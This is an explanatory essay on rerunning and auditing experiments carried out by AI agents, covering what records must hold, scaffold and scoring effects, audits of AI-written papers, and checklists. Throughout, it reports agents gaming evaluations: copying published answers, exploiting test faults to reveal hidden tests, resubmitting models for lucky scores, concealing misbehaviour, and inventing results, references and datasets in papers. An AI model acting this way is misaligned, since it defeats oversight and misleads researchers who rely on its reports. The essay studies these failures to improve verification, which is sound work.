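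An agent that can see the published result may copy it instead of calculating it. When Ye and colleagues left the key values in the papers, some agents' scores rose by 15 to 20 per cent or more because they copied the answers. A match can also be accidental. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced a published number almost exactly but used the wrong subset of the data, an error that comparing the two numbers alone would not have revealed.

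Blind rebuilds by several agents become a weaker test of whether a write-up is complete as the agents get better at guessing what it omits. Suppose a gap can be filled in two ways, and an agent chooses the right one half the time. Three independent rebuilds will all be right, and the gap will go unnoticed, one time in eight (0.5³). If each agent chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the gap will go unnoticed 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The real chance is probably higher, because agents trained on similar text share habits, as laboratories do. A human reader without those habits might still fill the gap wrongly.

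Developers have begun to train agents to fill gaps in papers' descriptions of their methods. Falck and colleagues call replication "underspecified by definition" because a paper compresses the research behind it. They trained an agent, Faraday, on the Replica tasks and rewarded it for convincing replications from incomplete accounts. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. The automatic judge scored it above both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks from its training set and on 60 per cent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on.

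The team's comparisons show that agents can fill the gaps in a paper's methods well or badly. One original experiment tested whether an agent in a computer game could learn skills and then use them on new tasks. Faraday ran a learning phase and transferred the skills learned in it. Claude's best attempt instead supplied a library that already contained the solutions. The resulting figure could look right even though the experiment had skipped the learning it was supposed to test.

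Faraday's skill helps in testing whether a finding holds, but it hides gaps in the paper's description of the experiment unless the agent lists each choice the text left open and how it made that choice. Kohler and colleagues could identify the party code as a gap because two agents had chosen differently and they could check the original program to see which was right.

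## What the record of an AI-run experiment has to contain

When an agent designs and runs a new experiment, there is no earlier program to compare its work with, so anyone who wants to rerun or judge it has to rely on what the agent and its scaffold saved at the time.

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to make a small language model less deceptive. The agent writes 2,000 training examples and fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on this narrow set of data. It asks the model 200 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and another language model, the grader, decides which answers are deceptive. The agent reports that the rate of deceptive answers fell from 30 to 10 per cent.

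### What a second team needs

Leaving an item out of the write-up can prevent a rerun, change its result, or only slow it down. The table gives the likely effect of each omission in this example.

| Item | What the second team needs | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, ideally the file of weights | Changes the result, or blocks the rerun if nobody can get that version |
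| Training data | The 2,000 examples, or the program that made them | Blocks the rerun |
| Training settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, which weights to train | Changes the result |
| Prompts | The 200 questions and any instructions before them | Blocks an exact rerun; new questions may change the result |
| Scaffold and tools | What the model can look up, run or remember during the test | Changes the result |
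| Sampling settings | How the program picks each word, and the longest answer allowed | Changes the result, often only a little |
| Seeds | The numbers that fix the program's random choices | Slows the work, because the team must average over several runs |
| Grader | The grading model, its version and its instructions | Changes the result |
| Exclusion rules | Which answers or runs the agent dropped | Changes the result |
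| Runs tried | Every version the agent trained and scored | Doesn't affect the rerun, but changes what the 10 per cent means |
| Stopping rule | What made the agent stop searching | Doesn't affect the rerun, but changes what the 10 per cent means |

An exclusion rule can change the result as much as the training does. Suppose the trained model gives 144 honest answers, 16 deceptive ones and 40 that avoid the question, while the untrained model never avoided it. If the agent drops the 40 evasive answers, the deception rate is 16 out of 160, or 10 per cent. If it counts them as deceptive, the rate is 56 out of 200, or 28 per cent, and the training has had almost no effect.

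The number of runs matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually better than the true value. Suppose the agent trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true deception rate of 15 per cent. If each version is tested on 200 questions, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent measurements will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate, at roughly 10 per cent. The improvement from the baseline of 30 per cent is real, but the agent has overstated it, and a second team that reruns the winning version should expect about 15 per cent. An agent that keeps training new versions until one scores 10 per cent will overstate its result for the same reason, so readers also need to know the stopping rule.

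Researchers also often don't release these items. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83 per cent of the work it covered disclosed code, but only 38 per cent disclosed seeds and traces, the step-by-step logs of what a system did.

### One model, two scaffolds

The scaffold can change a result more than anything else in the inventory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

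The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
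| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. A reader who had to guess a missing setting could easily guess wrong, because the model scored lower with low effort than with none in the standard scaffold.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to test what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A score becomes misleading when someone repeats it without naming the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent, obtained with the adapter, spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard scaffold. TNW had made the same comparison in its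 own coverage. Under the standard scaffold, the figures are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings again retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With OpenAI's scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

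The adapter also limits what anyone outside OpenAI can record. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the scaffold preserves between requests, so a log of the run would lack that reasoning even if ARC Prize saved everything it received.

### One set of attempts, three scores

A result can also depend on a scoring decision that researchers make after all the runs have finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the horizon is not the time the agent spends running.

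When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, its intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

Counting these attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

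The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. If a report gave only "71 hours", a second team could not tell whether its own result agreed. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a team that paraphrased the instructions might collect a different set of attempts.

### When the model changes or disappears

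Companies offer many of the strongest models only through their own servers. They retire old versions, and they may point a general product name at a newer version. If an agent recorded only the general name, a second team may not know which model the agent used. Recording the exact version identifies the model, but the team still can't use it if the company has withdrawn it.

The team could still run the experiment on the successor to test whether the finding holds for another model, which may be the more useful question. But if the result differs, the team can't tell whether the original was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

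In the invented example, the agent fine-tuned a model whose weights anyone can download and keep. If the grader was a hosted model, it is more likely to disappear. The second team can then run a new grader over both stored sets of 200 answers, and might find that 40 per cent were deceptive before training and 18 per cent afterwards. The new grader is stricter, but the rate still falls after training. Without the stored answers, a team that retrained the model and measured 18 per cent might conclude that the training had worked less well the second time.

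Some outside testers have access that a second team may never get. METR tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it calls "railfree", which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning. METR published its post only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved it. METR says the review was a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

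An unchanged model can answer the same question differently, usually by design. The program picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Reusing the same seed should make the random choices repeat. But neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees identical answers.

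A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. Imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model makes billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of processor and on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Rounding differences can also build up during training, so two runs with the same seed may produce slightly different models.

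The second team should therefore compare rates, not individual answers. If the true rate is 10 per cent in both runs and the two sets of 200 answers are independent, the measured rates will differ by more than about 6 points only one time in 20. A rerun that gave 14 per cent would be unremarkable, but 20 per cent would need an explanation.

### The agent's account and the record

The record of an AI-run experiment is what the software around the agent saves while the experiment runs, such as a log of every command and its output, the history of changes to the code, the model's raw answers and the grader's verdicts. The agent's write-up is less reliable because a language model generates it afterwards and may get it wrong, whereas the software logs each command as it runs.

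This holds only if the agent can't edit the record. A log that the agent can rewrite deserves little more trust than the write-up. The agent's step-by-step reasoning, if the scaffold saves it, deserves more trust than the write-up but less than a log the agent can't edit. It was written during the work and can reveal an intention that the write-up omits, but the model may have acted for reasons that don't appear in it.

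The record is most useful for establishing the order of events. Suppose the log shows the agent scored the trained model at 28 per cent at 14:10, added a rule to drop evasive answers at 14:25, and got 10 per cent at 14:30. The write-up may describe the rule accurately and still mislead, because readers will assume the agent chose it before seeing any scores.

A reader who has only the write-up can't detect this. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who read only the text would not notice even if an agent had invented all its ablation studies (tests of what happens when one part of a method is removed). *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that AI auditors were considerably more accurate at detecting all four faults in its test when they had the logs and code as well as the paper. One fault was choosing which results to report after seeing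 them, which an auditor can find by comparing the paper with the full set of outcomes in the logs.

### How often AI-written papers misreport their own experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how often agents' papers don't match the record. They asked each of three agents for three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The agents chose the research questions, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the papers. Two of the researchers together compared each paper with the code, logs and results files.

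| Agent | Paper disagrees with code or results | Invented or incorrect references | Experiments depart from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 17.9% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 33.3% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so the first column corresponds to about 2, 12 and 30 papers. That column covers numbers that didn't match the output, settings that differed from the code, and components the code didn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons with rival methods it had never run. Claude Code occasionally invented results when an experiment failed.

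The last column includes comparisons that an agent planned and then left out. Codex rarely reported anything false, but it departed from its plan slightly more often than Claude Code did. A paper can therefore be accurate and still omit a planned test that might have given an unfavorable result. Readers can find such omissions only if the record includes the original plan.

An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top venue.

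Each rate is based on one joint judgement per paper, and the three models now have successors. The rates also differed fifteenfold between agents given the same instructions, so no single rate of misreporting applies to AI-written papers in general.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, started from 188 repositories released by an automated research system called AutoSOTA, each meant to hold a report, code and results. They could not verify 92 of them because three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model.

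In 28 of the remaining 96 repositories, the report and the code disagreed. The most common fault, found in ten, was a method that ran but differed substantially from the one in the report. In one of these, the agent credited an improvement to a technique that its program did not use. In another seven, the test answers leaked into the training, the tuning or the choice of seed. Only one had results typed directly into the program, and none had an invented dataset.

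Shen and colleagues also reran the experiments and reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the 96 repositories. In eight of those 33, the report still misdescribed the method, which a check of the numbers alone would have missed.

The 63 results that failed to reproduce may still be true. One reported image-quality score was 32.24, but the rerun reached only 30.66. The auditors could run only the last stage because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. They classed the case as blocked rather than as a mismatch.

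People will have to do some of this checking for now. The team's automated auditor reached the right verdict on both the code and the figures for 71 per cent of the repositories, and Codex did so for 35 per cent. The reference verdicts could also be missing some faults, because the researchers used AI models to suggest possible ones and both could have overlooked the same problems.

Several projects build checks of this type into the production of a paper. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check on whether the functions, settings, figures and references in a generated report match the source files. The check found no substantive mismatch. But a report can quote its numbers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, and according to the paper, the result doesn't replace a separate audit of the claims.

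For *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the software, ran the experiments and drafted the text under a human author's direction. The planned record is unusually full. According to the paper, the final version will include the raw logs, the preregistered designs, a list of every adjustment made after seeing a result, and a program that compares each figure in the paper with the logs. Claude checked its own draft this way, which is weak reassurance unless others can repeat the check.

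### An audit of one published case

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment much like the invented one. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from a separate program.

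The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. In the invented example, honest answers rose from 70 to 90 per cent, a gain of 20 of the 30 possible points, or 67 per cent. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. The best method for reducing deception scored 82 per cent.

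The paper prints the agent's description of that method, which it calls a mini-paper. The table compares the paper with the inventory.

| Item | What the paper gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B-it, an open model | The exact revision of the file |
| Training data | Public sources, lists of facts and how to generate the examples | How many examples of each type; the total is "roughly 2,000 to 2,600" |
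| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes and most other settings | Little of importance |
| Prompts | The names of the tests, and a description of the training templates | The wording of the templates |
| Scaffold | The agents' roles, shared forum, memory and rules | The full briefing for deception |
| Sampling | The likeliest word each time, for the answers used in training | Settings for the test, which the mini-paper doesn't cover |
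| Seeds | 42 | How much the score varies with other seeds |
| Grader | For the final audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and how it scores | What to use if Anthropic withdraws that model |
| Exclusions | The rule for rejecting methods that damage other abilities, and the number of cheating attempts | Little of importance |
| Runs tried | A chart of every scored method, 163 for deception | A small mismatch in the totals |
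| Stopping rule | 48 hours, or when scores stop improving | How flat the scores must be |

Most of the gaps are small, and a second team should look first in the public repository of code and benchmarks that the paper links to. According to the mini-paper, the number of examples of each type is "given in the submission", meaning the agent's code. A team with only the text would have to guess those numbers and write its own templates. It could still test whether this kind of training reduces deception, but it would have no good reason to expect a result of exactly 82 per cent.

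The study handles differences between what an agent reports and what it actually ran better than most studies do. Each agent had to write its mini-paper before seeing a result, and the software then froze the text. A monitoring model compared the text with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the text left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run. Any later change to the code required new approval. The held-out test data was stored under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it.

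Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. They used a held-out test to choose among the leading methods, so that test is no longer fully independent. The evidence least affected by selection comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model questions another and a judge scores the worst behaviour. No method was chosen by its Petri score, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every comparison.

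The claim that the methods preserved general ability needs more care, because the rule rejected a method only if a score fell by clearly more than chance would explain. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Readers can see the limits of the claim only because the paper reports both the rule and the scores.

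Some of the agents' behaviour appears only in the record. An automatic monitor read 1,601 logs, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A description of the method would not have revealed the resubmissions, because the method hadn't changed.

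Anthropic's summary of the study gives 85 per cent for deception, but the paper gives 82 per cent. The numbers of methods printed on the charts for the ten faults add up to 1,660, but the paper reports 1,601 methods across all runs. A different way of calculating the score might explain the first discrepancy, and repeated submissions might explain the second. Neither affects the main finding, but a reader would need the stored scores to resolve them.

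A second team would also have to decide which claim to test. Checking that the winning method works means retraining Gemma with it, which takes one processor about half an hour and doesn't require Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether automated researchers can find such methods, the team would have to repeat the whole search with the same agent, or accept that using a newer one makes it a different experiment. The new search would probably produce a different winning method, which wouldn't count against the claim.

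### Asking the agent afterwards

The original authors could help the human replication teams because they remembered details they had never written down, or still had the notebooks and materials.

An agent may have no memory of an experiment once the session ends, because a language model works from its context, the text in front of it at a given moment, and the scaffold may discard that text. In Chen and colleagues' study, every attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent's own memory of earlier work was a file of what it had tried and how it had scored.

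Suppose that a month later someone asks the agent in the invented example why it dropped the 40 evasive answers. The agent reads the code and the write-up and gives a plausible reason. The reason may be right, but the agent has the same files as the second team and no memory of the decision. The log entry from 14:25 would contradict the agent if it claimed to have set the rule before the test.

Human authors also misremember and defend their work, but their memories are still evidence from outside the files. The agent's reply is new text that needs the same checking as the original write-up.

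The model's answer is more useful if the scaffold saved the whole session and the company still offers the model. Someone can then reload the session and ask the question with the model's failed attempts still in its context. The model could still give a false reason. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's internal incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

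Agents are easier to reach than scientists who have changed jobs, and a team can ask one the same question 20 times. If the replies give different reasons, none of them deserves much trust. Agreement is less informative, because copies of one model tend to make the same guess. The team learns more by asking the agent for the log entry that supports its answer, which anyone can then read. If no such entry exists, the team cannot find out why the agent made the choice, but it can measure how much the choice mattered by scoring the stored answers with and without the 40 evasive ones.

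## How complete is complete enough

A record can be complete enough to rerun an experiment but not to judge it, or the reverse. A team rerunning the experiment needs everything required to carry out each step, while a reader judging it needs to know what the steps measured, why the agent chose them and what else it tried.

### Rerunning and judging

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* gives an example of research that anyone could rerun and still misunderstand. The paper tested two automated research systems by asking them to write programs that learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Unknown to the systems, 20 or 30 per cent of the test strings had deliberately been given the wrong answer, so even a program that knew the rule should score only about 80 or 70 per cent. In one run with 30 per cent wrong answers, the system Agent Laboratory reported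 a score of 71 per cent, but it had used only part of the data it was given. In another run it made up its own dataset. The papers it wrote mentioned neither decision.

If someone had packaged either program with the data it actually used, another team could have rerun it and got the same score. That score still would not have measured performance on the test the researchers had set.

A reader can also reject a result without running anything. Both systems use an internal reward to decide which of their experiments to report. To see what drove this choice, the researchers took five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. The systems favoured experiments with strong test scores even when the other results were weak. A reader who knows this can infer that the reported scores are probably too high, and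 rerunning the winning program on the same test would not remove the bias.

Mathematics is the clearest case where people can accept a result without repeating the work behind it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The model was unreleased and OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so nobody outside the company could repeat that search, but a theorem with a valid Lean proof is true regardless of how the model found it.

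The versions of an experiment that an agent tried and dropped change what its result means. In mathematics, failed attempts don't affect whether the final proof is valid, but they do affect claims about the mathematician or model that produced it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in its release of math results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve.

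About 42 per cent of the manuscripts' main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have to judge the rest from the text. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Finding the error did not require repeating the model's search. OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts the day after their release. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

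Even a valid Lean proof may not support the manuscript that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

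The same kind of mismatch appears in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI released it in September, before the 722 manuscripts. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is proved in a somewhat different way. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

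A reader can accept a theorem that has a Lean proof, provided someone has checked that the formal statement matches the claim. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why the theorem is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

Some results meet neither standard. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. When the Hindustan Times reported this, the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could neither read the work nor repeat it.

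### What a rerun can check when the agent wrote the instructions

The case for rerunning AI-run experiments rests on a simple argument, but its premises pull against each other:

1. If an independent team reruns an experiment and gets the same result, nobody needs to trust the agent that first reported it.
2. The team can do this only if it has a sufficient description of the experiment.
3. The agent wrote the description.

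The third premise weakens the first because the independent team depends on the agent for its instructions. How much this matters depends on whether the rerun succeeds.

In the earlier hypothetical example, an agent reports that training on 2,000 examples reduced a model's deceptive answers from 30 to 10 per cent. Suppose another team follows the description, trains its own copy of the model, writes its own test questions, chooses its own grader and finds a similar fall. This is good evidence that the training works, even if the agent invented its figures or didn't follow the method it described. The team has tested that method itself, so its result doesn't depend on who wrote the description.

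However, if the team reuses the agent's questions and grader, it also inherits their faults. The agent could have created a misleading test without realising it, by repeatedly adjusting the test until the training appeared to work.

A failed rerun leaves more room for doubt, because a defender of the claim can always suggest that the agent left out a detail that mattered. A vague description therefore makes a false claim harder to refute. If a developer rewards an agent for findings that nobody refutes, the agent has an incentive to describe its methods vaguely.

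The third premise is partly untrue when the scaffold keeps records that the agent can't edit, because the scaffold then writes some of the description. If a rerun fails, the second team can compare the agent's instructions with the commands that ran. In the shape-sorting experiment, the logs included Agent Laboratory's reason for making up a dataset, which was to speed up training.

The researchers tested whether such records help an automated auditor tell if an AI-run study contained a fault. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time with only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

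Suppose that 10 of every 100 studies contain a serious fault, and that the auditor is equally accurate on faulty and sound studies. With the full record, it flags about 31 studies, of which seven are faulty. It clears the remaining 69 or so, including two or three faulty ones. About 4 per cent of the cleared studies are therefore faulty, compared with 10 per cent of all the studies. But most of the flagged studies are sound, so a person still has to examine them. With only the paper, nearly 10 per cent of the cleared studies would be faulty, almost the same share as before the audit.

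Even a perfect log shows only what the agent did, so a reader still has to decide whether the test measured deception. The reader must also trust whoever runs the logging software, usually the developer, who may want the result to look good. The developer can partly address this by depositing a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from the file, with an outside body as soon as the session ends. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer match the fingerprint. But the fingerprint can't reveal that the log was incomplete from the start, or that the developer ran 20 sessions and deposited a fingerprint for only one. To prevent that, the developer would have to register each session before it begins, much as researchers preregister a study.

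### Whether checklists improve reporting

Journals have tried to get better descriptions by giving authors a list of things to report. The best test of this concerns the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research, published in 2010 and endorsed by many journals. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which each item appeared. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

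The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and two trained assessors compared each one with the guidelines. None complied fully. The typical manuscript met 39.5 per cent of the relevant items if its authors had been asked for a checklist, and 36.8 per cent if they had not. Asking for a checklist significantly improved reporting on only one of the 38 items, raising the share of manuscripts that described the animals' living conditions from 52 to 74 per cent. It also added about three days to the time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

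Full compliance was a very strict goal, much like the cancer biology project's requirement that a description raise no questions. The trial could also have missed modest gains, because Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large ones and corrected for testing many items. With the checklist, 41.5 per cent of papers stated whether the animals were randomly assigned, compared with 29.1 per cent without it, though this comparison was exploratory and the team did not test it for significance. Still, the checklist barely changed the reporting of most items, so it is a weak remedy on its own. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so authors could give a page number for something that wasn't there.

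The evidence from *Nature* and its sister journals is more encouraging. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) looked at four items that help readers detect bias: random assignment, blinding, how the authors chose the sample size, and whether they excluded any animals. Before the change, none of 203 papers on animals reported all the relevant items. Afterwards 31 of 181 did, about one in six. Among similar papers from other journals, one of 164 did before the change and one of 189 did after it.

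An author could satisfy the checklist by saying that the experiment was not blinded. The improvement in description therefore doesn't show that the experiments got better, though a reader who knows there was no blinding can at least judge the result accordingly.

Automated scoring of methods sections shows a similar pattern. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* found that *Nature*'s average score rose by nearly two points over a few years. The average for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several calls for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. But neither comparison was randomised, and *Nature* may have changed in other ways at the same time. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, which compared *Nature* with *Cell*, concluded that the checklist alone was unlikely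 to explain the improvement in reporting the sex of animals.

The *Nature* journals asked for the checklist when authors were revising papers they hoped to publish, which may have made them take it more seriously. Hair and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reporting improves when someone assesses compliance during peer review. They also suggest using fewer items, because long checklists are hard to follow and assessors often disagree about whether a paper satisfies an item.

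Rules for AI-run research have so far required little that anyone checks. In 2025, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* observed that machine-learning conferences and journals mostly assessed the final paper, and only occasionally the code, even though AI-generated papers had already passed peer review at several venues. It recommended that they require and audit the full logs and code of AI-run studies. In mathematics, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory panel formed by OpenAI urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for the 722 manuscripts, but it gave only the average computing power and left out the prompts.

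An agent can complete a checklist in seconds, so a completed checklist is even weaker evidence of care from an agent than from a human author. But software can verify some of the answers. For example, it can check that the number of runs in the paper matches the log, and that the program called the stated model version. A journal could reserve its human reviewers for the items that need judgement, such as whether the test questions measure what the paper claims.

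### Shared code and containers

Sharing code provides much of the information that a checklist can only prompt authors to report. The code contains the exclusion rule, the statistical test and the order of the steps, including details the author never thought to mention. A container packages a program with the software it needs, as Niepel and colleagues wanted for their image processing.

Containers remove one common cause of failed reproductions and save the second team days of installation work. They don't solve the problems of hosted models and differing processors, and they may not include data that the authors have no right to share. A container also doesn't prove that its contents produced the published result, since an agent could build it afterwards from a tidied version of the code.

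Rerunning the program in a container also cannot show that it does what the paper claims. One of the AutoSOTA repositories discussed earlier had results typed directly into the program, so it would print the same figures on every run. The second team can catch some faults of this kind by changing the input. In the shape-sorting task, half of the strings should be accepted and half rejected, so if the team shuffles the answers at random and retrains the program, the program's accuracy should drop to about 50 per cent. If it stays at 71 per cent, something is wrong with the program or the test. This check takes only a few minutes more than a plain rerun.

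A container can also hide what a result depends on. If a finding disappears with the next version of a library, nobody will notice while everyone uses the same container. Authors should therefore also provide the code in a form that others can read and change.

### The blind rebuild test

Before publishing a description, its authors can test it on people or agents who have not seen the experiment. In a blind rebuild, several independent teams receive the text and the materials it says are available, but not the code or the results. Each team writes its own version of the experiment and runs it. The authors decide in advance how close a new result must be to the original, then count how many teams' results are that close. Kohler and colleagues did much the same with AI agents and published social science papers.

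Passing such a test a few times is weak evidence that a description is sufficient. If a share p of all competent rebuilds would fail, the chance that n independent rebuilds all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Rebuilds, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
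|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

After ten successes and no failures, up to about a quarter of future rebuilds could still fail. Lowering that upper limit to below 5 per cent takes 59 successes in a row, or 93 attempts if one fails. Few laboratories could repeat a mouse experiment 59 times just to test its description, but doing so for a short computer experiment might cost less than a researcher's weekly salary.

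AI agents make it easy to run many rebuilds, but the calculation assumes that the rebuilders are independent, and copies of one model aren't. Suppose a description doesn't say how to count evasive answers, each model has its own fixed way of counting them, and 30 per cent of the available models count them wrongly. If 59 copies of one randomly chosen model do the rebuilds, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 59 will succeed, because that is the chance that the model counts correctly. The 59 copies therefore provide about as much information on this point as one copy. If 59 independent rebuilders each had a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them would succeed would be less than one in a billion.

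In practice, copies of the same model vary a little between runs, so repeated attempts can uncover some gaps. Using models from different developers helps more. If five models have unrelated habits and each has a 70 per cent chance of filling the gap correctly, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. But models from different developers may still share habits, and even five independent successes leave a possible failure rate of 45 per cent. Having a few people from outside the original group rebuild the experiment as well would make the test more demanding.

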